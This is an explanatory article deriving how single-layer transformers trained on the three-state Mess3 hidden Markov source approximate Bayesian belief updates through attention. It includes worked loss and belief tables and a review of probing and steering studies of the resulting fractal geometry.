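# How single-layer transformers predict the next token: deriving attention patterns, value-output vectors and embeddings from optimal prediction

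## What a single-layer transformer computes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or arbitrary symbols, and most commonly gives a probability to every token that could come next. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard architecture for large language models. Large models stack dozens of layers; GPT-3 has 96. A single-layer transformer has one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the sequence, followed by one small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Such a model is too weak for practical writing, but its mathematics is short, and for some artificial sources of data researchers can work out on paper much of what it will learn. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025),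 in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, did this for a family of sources that produce three different tokens. They adapted the theory of optimal prediction to the arithmetic of attention and compared the result with networks they had trained.

### The loss and its floor

At each position, the network takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is one bit if that probability was one half and three bits if it was one eighth. The training algorithm in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) runs the network on a sequence, adds up this loss over the positions, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats with the next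 sequence.

Averaged over everything the source can produce, the sum becomes a cross-entropy. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, write it as

$$\langle \mathcal{L}_\theta\rangle = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} -\big\langle \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(x_\ell \mid x_1,\dots,x_{\ell-1})\big\rangle_Q ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $Q$ for the true distribution of the source, and the angle brackets for an average over sequences from $Q$. (This sum includes the first token, with nothing before it. The one in Phuong and Hutter starts at the second, because their network needs a token of input before it can predict anything.)

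Suppose that after some context the source emits the tokens 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A network that gives exactly those probabilities pays 1.5 bits on average. If it gives a third to each token it pays 1.585 bits, and if it puts 0.8 on the likeliest token and 0.1 on each of the others it pays 1.822. No choice does better than 1.5. To see why, write $P(z)$ for the network's probability of token $z$ and $Q(z)$ for the true one, and assume that every token has some chance of appearing. Since $\ln u \le u-1$, with equality only at $u=1$,

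$$\sum_z Q(z)\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)} \;\le\; \sum_z Q(z)\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}-1\right) = \sum_z P(z)-\sum_z Q(z) = 0 .$$

The left-hand side is the loss of the true distribution minus the loss of the network, so the network's loss can at best equal that of the true distribution, and it does so only when $P$ and $Q$ agree on every token. The network's excess loss (0.085 and 0.322 bits for the two wrong guesses above) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

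Riechers and colleagues apply the same inequality to every context at every position. Their result does not assume attention, so it holds for transformers, recurrent networks and any other model with this training objective. The minimum loss depends only on the source, so anyone who knows the source can compute that minimum, and the probabilities that achieve it, without a network. Whether a particular network can reach that minimum depends on its architecture.

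### From tokens to probabilities

Each position starts with an embedding, the sum of a learned vector for the token and a learned vector for its place in the sequence. Without the position vector, attention at the last position would return the same result for the sequence 0, 1, 2 as for 1, 0, 2. Piotrowski and colleagues used vectors with 64 entries and analysed inputs of up to ten tokens from a vocabulary of three, so only thirty different embeddings occur.

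The embedding enters the residual stream, the vector that the network keeps at each position. Every later component reads linearly from this stream and adds its output back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

An attention head multiplies the residual vector $\vec x$ at each position by two learned matrices, which gives a query $\vec q = W_Q\vec x$ and a key $\vec k = W_K\vec x$. The inner product of the query at one position, the destination $d$, with the key at another, the source $s$, is a score for how much the destination should take from the source. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

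$$A_{d,s} = \frac{e^{\vec q_d\cdot\vec k_s/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{s'=1}^{d} e^{\vec q_d\cdot\vec k_{s'}/\sqrt{d_h}}}\quad\text{for } s\le d, \qquad A_{d,s}=0\quad\text{for } s>d .$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The causal mask sets the weights for later positions to zero so that the network can't copy the next token during training. Together the weights make up the attention pattern.

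Two more matrices determine what travels. The value-output vector, or OV vector, of a source is $\vec v_s = W_O W_V \vec x_s$, and the head adds a weighted sum of these vectors to the stream at the destination:

$$\vec x_d^{\,\mathrm{mid}} = \vec x_d^{\,\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{s\le d} A_{d,s}\,\vec v_s .$$

Almost everything in the derivation comes from these two formulas. The query-key circuit ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) sets how much information moves from each source to each destination, and the output-value circuit ($W_O$ and $W_V$) sets what information moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study either circuit while holding the other fixed. A layer with several heads repeats the calculation with separate matrices for each head and adds up the results.

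The MLP comes after attention. It expands the 64 numbers at a position to 256, applies a non-linear function to each, and compresses them back to 64, which it adds to the stream. It processes each position separately, with the same weights, so it can transform the information attention has moved to a position but cannot bring in information from other positions. The unembedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, then turns the stream into one number per vocabulary token (the logits), and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

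GPT-2 and similar models also apply layer normalisation, which rescales the residual vector before each of these steps. The formulas above omit it, as do Elhage and colleagues, who reason that the neighbouring weights can absorb it except for a scale factor that varies with the input.

### Three positions worked through

This example uses the sequence 0, 1, 2 and tracks only two coordinates of the stream. The OV vectors are (2, 0) for token 0, (−1, 1) for token 1 and (−1, −1) for token 2, regardless of position. The scaled score is zero at the current position and falls by ln 2, about 0.693, with each step back, so the exponentials are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Dividing them by their sum gives the attention weights.

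| Destination | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 2 | Weight on position 3 | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | (0, 0.667) |
| 3 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | (−0.571, −0.286) |

To finish the prediction at position 3, suppose that each token's embedding is a tenth of its OV vector in these two coordinates. Adding the head's output to the current token's embedding, (−0.1, −0.1), gives a residual stream of (−0.671, −0.386) after attention. Also suppose that the MLP adds nothing and that the rows of the unembedding matrix are the three OV vectors. The logits are then −1.34, 0.29 and 1.06, and the softmax gives tokens 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.06, 0.30 and 0.64. If the next token is 2, the loss at this position is about 0.6 bits.

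The scores in this example depend only on the distance between tokens, even though the place vectors label absolute positions (third, seventh). Elhage and colleagues explain how a one-layer model can produce such scores. If the place vectors consist of sine and cosine waves, a shift along the sequence rotates the vector, and the query-key matrices can pick out a fixed offset by applying the matching rotation. In one-layer models trained on text, Elhage and colleagues also found a few heads whose attention depends mainly on relative position.

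### What the arithmetic rules out

Exponentials are positive, so every weight is positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights at each destination add to one. The output of a head is therefore a weighted average of OV vectors. In the example, it always lies within the triangle with corners (2, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A single head can give a source more weight at one destination than at another, but it cannot reverse the direction of that source's OV vector.

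Because the attention weights must sum to 1, scores that fall evenly with distance do not make a token's weight fade at a constant rate near the start of the sequence. In the example, the exponentiated scores halve with every step back, but the weight on position 1 goes from 1 to 1/3 to 1/7 down its column. It shrinks by a factor of 3, then 7/3, and the factor approaches 2 only as the sequence grows. If optimal prediction requires a token's influence to fade at a constant rate, the scores or the lengths of the OV vectors must compensate for the normalisation.

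The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the query and key matrices contain, and the head adds that position's vector in full. Text models often reduce the effect of this by starting every input with a special marker, which Phuong and Hutter include in their general description. The models of Piotrowski and colleagues have no such marker, so their first position holds an ordinary token that carries information about the data source.

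The OV vectors are the most tightly restricted part of the computation. In the first layer, the residual stream at a source holds just the embedding, so $\vec v_s$ depends only on the token and position there. A 1 at position five contributes the same vector whether a 0 or a 2 came before it. With ten positions and three tokens there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, and for each one the head's output at the last position is a weighted average of ten vectors from the same set of thirty. The attention scores are almost as restricted, since each depends only on the embeddings at its source and destination. Other tokens affect an attention weight only through the softmax denominator. A second layer would not have this restriction, because its inputs already contain the first layer's mixtures.

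### Step-by-step updating in a parallel layer

For many sources, the best predictor needs a computation that a single attention layer cannot perform under these limits. When a source moves among hidden states, an ideal observer keeps an estimate of the current state, called a belief state, and updates it with each token. How far a token shifts the estimate depends on the previous estimate, so computing the tenth estimate requires the ninth, which requires the eighth. An attention layer instead computes all positions at once from their embeddings, so its result at position nine is not an input at position ten. Piotrowski and colleagues study this mismatch.

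More layers would help, since each one can build on the results of the last. *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer that approximates the ideal update over a window of the last $M$ tokens, using $M+1$ layers with one head each. This shows that $M+1$ layers are enough, though a different design might need fewer. But the paper also cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision cannot carry out computations that need many sequential steps, and one layer is the minimum depth for a transformer with attention.

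Trained transformers contain estimates that closely resemble the ideal observer's. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used linear regression to recover those estimates from the residual streams of small trained networks. They noted that they had not tested how the networks arrive at the estimates, or whether anything like a circuit for Bayesian updating exists.

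To find out what a single-layer transformer computes, Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of one-layer networks without MLPs, trained on text, and read the products as tables of which tokens raise the probability of which others. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare understanding these networks to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer mysterious but is too large for anyone to keep in their head.

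Piotrowski and colleagues work in the other direction. They start from the known probabilities of the source, write down the optimal update, modify it into a sum with a separate term for each token, and solve for the attention weights and OV vectors that would produce that sum. They then test the theory against the trained network. However, they had already noticed in trained models that attention fades exponentially with distance, and this encouraged the assumption on which the derivation rests. The resulting equations also cover the embeddings and the relative lengths of the OV vectors, which go well beyond that observation.

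Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, does not change the network's behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues point out. No theory of prediction could therefore determine the individual entries of $W_Q$ or $W_V$. Such a theory can determine the attention pattern, which the rotation does not change, and the images of the OV vectors and embeddings under a linear map from the 64-dimensional stream to a much smaller space, which is a plane for a source with three hidden states.

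## Computing the best possible prediction for a hidden Markov source

The derivation starts from the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to the next token. For a hidden Markov model (HMM), these can be computed with a few lines of matrix arithmetic. An HMM moves at random among a fixed set of states and emits a token with each move. An observer sees only the tokens.

### The update rule

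One matrix per token describes the whole source. In the matrix $T^{(z)}$ for token $z$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $z$ and moves to state $j$. Summing these matrices over all tokens gives the ordinary transition matrix $T$, whose rows each sum to one.

The observer's belief state $\eta$ is a row vector that lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. When token $z$ arrives, the observer multiplies the belief by that token's matrix and normalises:

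$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(z)}}{\eta\,T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}} .$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. This is Bayes' rule. Entry $j$ of the numerator is the probability that the source emitted $z$ and is now in state $j$, and the denominator is the total probability of $z$. To compute its belief after a sequence of tokens, the observer starts from the long-run distribution $\pi$, which satisfies $\pi = \pi T$, and applies the rule to each token in turn.

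The denominator $\eta T^{(z)}\mathbf 1$ is the probability that the next token is $z$, so it is also the prediction. Similarly, the probability that the tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ follow in that order is $\eta\,T^{(a)}T^{(b)}T^{(c)}\mathbf 1$, which depends on the past only through $\eta$. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same probability to every possible future, so the observer can discard the past tokens and keep only the belief.

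Next-token probabilities alone would not be enough. Shai and colleagues give the example of a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. An observer who has seen nothing, one who has seen 1, 0 and one who has seen 0, 1 all assign probability 1/2 to the next token being 0. But the probability that the token after next is a 1 is 1/2 for the first observer, 3/4 for the second and zero for the third. Training a network only on next tokens still favors keeping these cases apart, because the token after next will be the next token one position later.

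### Why researchers use a small source

The update requires the matrices, which nobody knows for natural text. Shai and colleagues note that any source of token sequences is an HMM if infinitely many states are allowed, so the theory does not exclude text. However, they expect a realistic source to have more states than the residual stream has dimensions, and calculating exact beliefs soon requires too much computation.

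With a small artificial source, an experimenter can calculate the correct belief and prediction for every context, run the network on every possible input, and compare the results. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) makes the same argument for testing interpretability methods on HMMs. However, a result for a source with three states and three tokens may not carry over to language.

Infinitely many HMMs can generate the same token statistics, so the choice of source HMM is not unique. Shai and colleagues expect a trained network to reflect beliefs about the hidden states of the smallest one.

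### The Mess3 source

Mess3 is a family of HMMs with three states and three tokens. Shai and colleagues and Piotrowski and colleagues both trace it to Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*. Two numbers define a member of the family: $x$, the chance of moving to each of the other states, and $\alpha$, the strength of a state's preference for its own token. Number the states 0, 1 and 2 after the tokens they prefer, and write $y = 1-2x$ for the chance of staying put and $\beta = (1-\alpha)/2$ for the chance of each non-preferred token. The source first moves (or stays) and then emits a token according to the state it has arrived in, so each matrix entry is a product of two probabilities:

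$$T^{(z)}_{ij}=m_{ij}\,e_{jz},\qquad m_{ij}=\begin{cases}y&\text{if } i=j\\ x&\text{if } i\neq j\end{cases}\qquad e_{jz}=\begin{cases}\alpha&\text{if } j=z\\ \beta&\text{if } j\neq z\end{cases}$$

The running example has $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, one of the settings on which Piotrowski and colleagues trained a network. The source stays where it is with probability 0.7 and emits the preferred token with probability 0.6, which gives

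$$T^{(0)}=\begin{bmatrix}0.42&0.03&0.03\\0.09&0.14&0.03\\0.09&0.03&0.14\end{bmatrix},\quad
T^{(1)}=\begin{bmatrix}0.14&0.09&0.03\\0.03&0.42&0.03\\0.03&0.09&0.14\end{bmatrix},\quad
T^{(2)}=\begin{bmatrix}0.14&0.03&0.09\\0.03&0.14&0.09\\0.03&0.03&0.42\end{bmatrix}.$$

The three states are interchangeable, so the starting belief gives each a probability of one third. After a first 0, multiplying this belief by $T^{(0)}$ gives (0.200, 0.067, 0.067), which sums to 1/3, and dividing by that sum gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). After a second 0, multiplying by $T^{(0)}$ again gives (0.288, 0.052, 0.052). These sum to 0.392, the probability that a 0 follows a single 0, and dividing by that sum gives state 0 a probability of 0.735.

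| Tokens so far | Belief in states 0, 1, 2 | Probability that the next token is 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.392, 0.304, 0.304 |
| 0, 0 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.422, 0.289, 0.289 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.433, 0.283, 0.283 |
| endless run of 0s | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.440, 0.280, 0.280 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.329, 0.373, 0.298 |
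| 1, 0 | 0.513, 0.316, 0.171 | 0.373, 0.329, 0.298 |

The value for the endless run is the belief that another 0 leaves unchanged. Writing $b$ for the belief in state 0, the update for a 0 is

$$b' = \frac{0.09+0.33\,b}{0.26+0.22\,b},$$

and setting $b'=b$ gives $0.22b^2-0.07b-0.09=0$, so $b = 9/11$. However long the run, the observer can never be sure of the state, because the source may just have moved.

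The first 0 raises the belief in state 0 by 0.267, the second by 0.135 and the third by 0.054. The same token has a different effect each time because the current belief has changed, which also changes the denominator. A single attention layer has trouble reproducing this dependence on earlier results. The last two rows show that the order of the tokens matters too.

Assigning a probability of one third to every token gives a loss of 1.585 bits. The ideal predictor's average loss is 1.574 bits after a single 0 and 1.550 bits after an endless run of 0s, so knowing the context never lowers the average loss by more than 0.035 bits on this source. A network has to learn the structure of the beliefs from differences this small.

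### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Three probabilities that sum to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle called the belief simplex. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre is the starting belief. Each of the three tokens moves the point by its own fixed map from the triangle into itself. Each map takes straight lines to straight lines, so it turns a triangle into a smaller triangle.

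In the running example, all reachable beliefs lie inside the triangle whose corners are the three endless-run beliefs, (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) and its counterparts for tokens 1 and 2. The update for a 0 shrinks this triangle to one with corners (0.818, 0.091, 0.091), (0.429, 0.429, 0.143) and (0.429, 0.143, 0.429). The updates for 1 and 2 produce matching triangles at the other two corners. The three small triangles touch at their tips and leave a triangular hole in the middle. (The exact touching is a coincidence of these parameters. At other values the triangles can overlap or come apart.)

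The last token determines which of three small triangles the belief is in. The token before that determines which of three smaller triangles inside it the belief is in, and so on, so the last $n$ tokens select one of $3^n$ triangles. The possible beliefs form a slightly distorted Sierpiński triangle, a fractal in which each part repeats the pattern of the whole.

Each sequence leads to a different belief in this example, so the 88,572 contexts of one to ten tokens give as many different points. Each point also has its own next-token probabilities, so a table that looks only at the last few tokens can never be exactly right. Marzen and Crutchfield make the more general point that for most random processes, the smallest set of features that predicts as well as possible is uncountably infinite. But the triangles shrink quickly, so ignoring distant tokens changes the prediction only slightly.

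Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020), in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, treat the set of beliefs (which they call mixed states) as the attractor of an iterated function system, the kind of repeated random mapping that generates many textbook fractals. Their sequel, *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), adds that the system is place-dependent, meaning that the probability of each map depends on the current point. In the table, for example, the probability of a 0 rises from 0.333 to 0.392 after the first 0.

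### Finding the triangle in a trained network

Shai and colleagues tested whether this figure appears inside a transformer. They used Mess3 with $x=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.85$, which changes state less often than the running example and whose tokens are clearer evidence of the state. As a run of one token grows, the belief in the matching state approaches 0.989. If a single 0 follows a long run of 1s, state 1 is still more likely than state 0, with probability 0.570 against 0.395. In the running example, the same 0 would make the two states equally likely.

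Their network had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. They trained it for a million steps on batches of 64 fresh sequences. They then ran every possible input through it, recorded the residual stream $a_i$ after the last layer, and calculated the exact belief $b_i$ for the same input. Ordinary least-squares regression found the matrix $W$ and offset $c$ that minimise

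$$\sum_i \lVert b_i-(Wa_i+c)\rVert^2 .$$

If the beliefs are a linear function of the stream, the fitted points $Wa_i+c$ will reproduce the fractal. They reproduced it closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0004 before the final layer normalisation and 0.0003 after it, or a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A regression with 64 input variables can fit a good deal by chance, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. They fitted the map on a random 20% of the transformer's inputs and measured the error on the other 80%, repeating this a thousand times, and the error hardly changed. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the fractal as a target but removes its connection with the sequences. The regression then mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. When they repeated the original fit at earlier stages of training, the fitted fractal was blurred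 at first and sharpened as the loss fell.

Farrugia-Roberts (*Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, 2026) repeated the experiment with 16 random initialisations and ten times as much training. The excess loss and the regression error both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. He trained one network ten times longer still, for 100 million steps, and its regression error eventually rose again and began to level off. He suggests that the network may be settling on a representation that is close to the ideal beliefs but that it can actually compute. He claims only a correlation between better representations and better predictions.

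### From decoding to computation

Experiments on Mess3 cannot show that a network represents beliefs as opposed to next-token probabilities. In the running example, the probability of each token is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in the matching state. Because this relationship is linear, linear regression cannot distinguish the two on this source, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. A network that predicts well must hold its predictions in some form at the last layer, so the fractal there is less surprising than it looks. Good prediction doesn't guarantee the fractal, though, because the unembedding reads logits from the residual stream, and these follow the logarithms of the probabilities. A network could therefore predict well with a curved version of the figure. To separate beliefs from next-token probabilities,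 Shai and colleagues used a different source, RRXOR.

Successful decoding does not always show that training created the information. Abdullah X trained two-layer transformers on HMMs with four states and six tokens and found that beliefs were about as easy to decode from an untrained network with the same design. Decoding them directly from the last four tokens worked as well or better. This is a reason for caution about such regressions, but less so for the Mess3 result, where the error fell during training. Abdullah X also stopped training once a network came within 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) of the optimum. On the running example, a network that ignored its input and assigned each token probability 1/3 would meet that threshold.

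Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They took the Mess3 network that Shai and colleagues had trained and tried to change its predictions. They fitted beliefs to the stream after the final layer normalisation, pushed the stream along the fitted directions towards a new belief, and checked whether the output changed to match. With ordinary least squares, the fit was almost perfect (mean squared error 0.000095), but the pushes had virtually no effect on the output.

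The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance with the belief, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the activations, $n$ the number of data points and $\lambda$ a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has $\lambda=0$, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a faint correlation. In this network, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 92% of the squared weight.

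With a suitable penalty, the fitted directions did steer the output. The mean squared error between the steered and correct predictions fell from 0.214 to 0.002, about as low as Emneby and colleagues reached when they trained directions specifically for steering. But the directions fitted with the penalty visibly distort the triangle, and their decoding error is about forty times larger. The network's output does depend on a plane that carries belief-like information, but a different plane gives the cleanest picture of the fractal. Patching experiments in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), on transformers trained on pairs of interacting sources that include Mess3, also suggest that beliefs affect the output.

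Even successful steering at the last layer reveals little about how the network computes a belief. Only the unembedding and the softmax follow that layer, so the experiment identifies the directions that the unembedding uses. The multiplications and divisions of the update rule, or whatever the network does in their place, happen earlier. Simplex (2025), the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, notes in a progress report that Shai and colleagues measured the residual stream only after MLPs had acted on it. Their data therefore cannot separate the effect of attention from that of the MLPs.

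## Restricting the optimal update to what one attention layer can do

Piotrowski and colleagues recorded the residual stream of their single-layer networks after attention and again after the MLP. After the MLP, the activations for Mess3 form the fractal of exact beliefs. Before it, they form a different, intermediate fractal. An earlier paper by Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, described this intermediate fractal as distinct from the belief geometry but closely related to it. Their formula for it is a version of the belief update that uses only operations attention can perform.

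### One correction per token

The OV vector at a source position depends only on the token and the position, and in networks trained on Mess3, the attention weights depend almost entirely on distance. A token's contribution can therefore depend on which token it is and how long ago it appeared, but not on the rest of the context.

Piotrowski and colleagues take this contribution to be the change that the token would make if the observer had seen nothing else. Imagine an observer who starts from the long-run distribution $\pi$, sees only the token $z_s$ at position $s$, and wants to know the state at a later position $d$. The observer applies Bayes' rule once, then multiplies by the transition matrix $T$ once for each of the $d-s$ moves that follow. Subtracting $\pi$ from the result leaves the correction that this token alone justifies. The constrained belief update starts from $\pi$ and adds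 one such correction for every token:

$$\vec r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\pi\,T^{(z_s)}\,T^{\,d-s}}{\pi\,T^{(z_s)}\mathbf 1}-\pi\right).$$

In terms of probabilities, with $S_d$ for the hidden state at position $d$ and $Z_s$ for the token at position $s$, the same formula reads

$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid Z_s=z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big].$$

The entries of each correction sum to zero, so the total still sums to one. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the total's individual entries are between zero and one.

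For Mess3 the sum becomes very simple. After a single 0, Bayes' rule gives the three states probabilities $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\beta$, which are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the running example. The correction is therefore (0.267, −0.133, −0.133). The transition matrix has $1-2x$ on its diagonal and $x$ everywhere else, so it equals $1-3x$ times the identity matrix plus a matrix filled with $x$. The second part has no effect on a correction whose entries sum to zero. Each move thus multiplies the correction by the decay eigenvalue $\zeta = 1-3x$, which is 0.55 here. Writing $c=\alpha-\beta$, the constrained belief in state $i$ is

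$$r_i=\frac13+c\left(N_i-\frac{N_0+N_1+N_2}{3}\right),\qquad N_i=\sum_{s\,:\,z_s=i}\zeta^{\,d-s}.$$

$N_i$ is a discounted count of token $i$. An occurrence at the current position counts as 1, and each step further back multiplies that weight by 0.55. The constrained belief depends on the differences between the three discounted counts, scaled by $c$, which is 0.4 in the running example. After the sequence 0, 1 the counts are 0.55, 1 and 0, and the belief is (0.347, 0.527, 0.127).

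Piotrowski and colleagues assume that this formula describes attention and then test that assumption, which they call an ansatz. They did not obtain the formula by minimising the loss over everything an attention layer could do.

### Comparison with exact updating

| Tokens so far | Exact belief in states 0, 1, 2 | Constrained belief in states 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 |
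| 0, 0 | 0.735, 0.133, 0.133 | 0.747, 0.127, 0.127 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.788, 0.106, 0.106 | 0.827, 0.086, 0.086 |
| endless run of 0s | 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.926, 0.037, 0.037 |
| 0, 1 | 0.316, 0.513, 0.171 | 0.347, 0.527, 0.127 |
| endless run of 1s, then 0 | 0.429, 0.429, 0.143 | 0.437, 0.526, 0.037 |

The constrained and exact updates agree for one token, because there are no other tokens to take into account. On a run of 0s, the constrained update raises the belief in state 0 by 0.267, then 0.147, then 0.081. These gains shrink by a factor of 0.55 each time, whereas the exact gains shrink faster as the observer becomes more confident.

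The constrained sum overshoots because it counts evidence that the tokens share in full for each token. The source usually stays in the same state, so two 0s in a row mostly reflect that one state, and the second 0 is partly expected after the first. This also affects the last row of the table, where the discounted count for the long run of 1s is 1.22. That is more than the newest token can contribute, so the sum still favours state 1 when an exact observer would consider states 0 and 1 equally likely.

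On some sequences, the constrained update undercounts the evidence instead. With much weaker evidence, at $\alpha=0.4$, an endless run of 0s gives a constrained belief of 0.481 in state 0 and an exact belief of 0.492. Under Bayes' rule, weak pieces of evidence that agree can reinforce each other, and a plain sum leaves out this effect. But averaged over sequences from the source, the constrained corrections are always somewhat too large. In the running example, shrinking them all by 12% would minimise the average squared error.

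The February 2025 preprint contains a slip in the formula. Its appendix gives the version above, which averages over the states and then normalises. The main text uses a shorthand, $\pi T^{|z}$, where $T^{|z}$ is $T^{(z)}$ with each row divided by its sum. The appendix treats the two as equivalent for Mess3, but they give different results. After a single 0 in the running example, the shorthand gives a belief of 0.522 in state 0 instead of 0.600. It weights all three previous states equally, even though the 0 is evidence about the previous state, because a source in state 0 emits a 0 next with probability 0.48 and a source in either of the other states does so with probability 0.26.

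For Mess3, this has little effect on the comparison with trained networks. The three tokens play interchangeable roles, so the shorthand correction points in the same direction as the correct one but is 0.71 times as long. The whole figure therefore shrinks without changing shape. In a less symmetrical source, the direction could also change, so the appendix form is the one to use.

### The range in which the formula fits

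To compare the formula with trained networks, Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of $\alpha$ and $x$ values. They plotted the activations between attention and the MLP using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, without using the beliefs. The plots closely match the constrained belief geometry for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside this range the deviations grow gradually, but the overall structure remains similar. Piotrowski and colleagues left fully explaining the deviations to future work, and Simplex wrote in July 2025 that it had "a few leads".

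In the discounted-count formula, $\alpha$ enters only through the factor $c$, which multiplies every correction equally. So for a given $x$, the constrained geometry has the same shape for every $\alpha$. At $x=0.15$, for example, the figure for $\alpha=0.2$ is the figure for $\alpha=0.6$ reflected through the centre and halved in size. Activations have no natural unit of length, so a difference in size can't explain a mismatch between the plots. The trained networks must be producing figures whose shape changes with $\alpha$.

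One reason to expect this comes from expanding Bayes' rule in powers of $c$. The probability that state $j$ emits token $z$ is

$$e_{jz}=\tfrac13\,(1+c\,g_{jz}),\qquad g_{jz}=\begin{cases}2&\text{if } j=z\\-1&\text{if } j\neq z.\end{cases}$$

For a given path through the hidden states, the probability of all the tokens is a product of such factors. Multiplying it out gives, apart from a constant,

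$$1+c\sum_s g_s+c^2\sum_{s<s'}g_s\,g_{s'}+\dots,$$

where $g_s$ is the value for the state and token at position $s$. Averaging over all the paths that end in a given state turns this into a belief. The terms with a single $g$ then give exactly the constrained update. The terms in $c^2$ depend on pairs of tokens, and an OV vector in the first layer cannot depend on a pair.

The constrained update is therefore correct to first order when each token is weak evidence. At $\alpha=1/3$, every state emits every token equally often, so $c$ is zero and the context provides no information. The approximation gets worse as $\alpha$ moves away from 1/3 in either direction. The following figures are for $x=0.15$.

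| $\alpha$ | $c^2$ | Exact belief in state 0 after endless 0s | Constrained belief in state 0 after endless 0s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.407 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.122 | 0.037 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.481 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.818 | 0.926 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.941 | 1.370 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.815 |

The failure is clearest at $\alpha=1$, where each state emits only its own token. The latest token then reveals the state, earlier tokens add no information, and the exact beliefs are the three corners of the triangle. The constrained update still adds corrections from older tokens, so its beliefs form a full fractal. After the sequence 1, 0, it gives the states "probabilities" of 0.817, 0.367 and −0.183, although the source is certainly in state 0.

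At less extreme values, too, the sum can leave the triangle of possible beliefs. Runs of a single token are the worst case when $\zeta$ is positive. Requiring all three entries to stay between zero and one for every possible sequence gives

$$\tfrac13-x\;\le\;\alpha\;\le\;\tfrac13+2x .$$

At $x=0.15$ this allows values of $\alpha$ from about 0.18 to 0.63, very close to the range in which Piotrowski and colleagues found a good match. The agreement is only suggestive, because a residual stream can hold any vector, and the network could shrink an oversized figure back into the triangle with a linear map. The limits also depend on $x$, whereas Piotrowski and colleagues give one range for $\alpha$. At $x=0.05$ the sums stay inside the triangle only for $\alpha$ between 0.28 and 0.43. Training networks at $x=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.55$ would be a useful test. If the formula still fits there, leaving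 the triangle is not what makes it fail.

### The best additive predictor

The constrained update computes each position's contribution as if the other tokens did not exist. An observer who can only sum contributions from separate positions can do better by choosing them jointly to minimize the average error. Simplex describes the constrained update as the belief such an observer should hold, but taken literally, that describes the formula with jointly chosen contributions.

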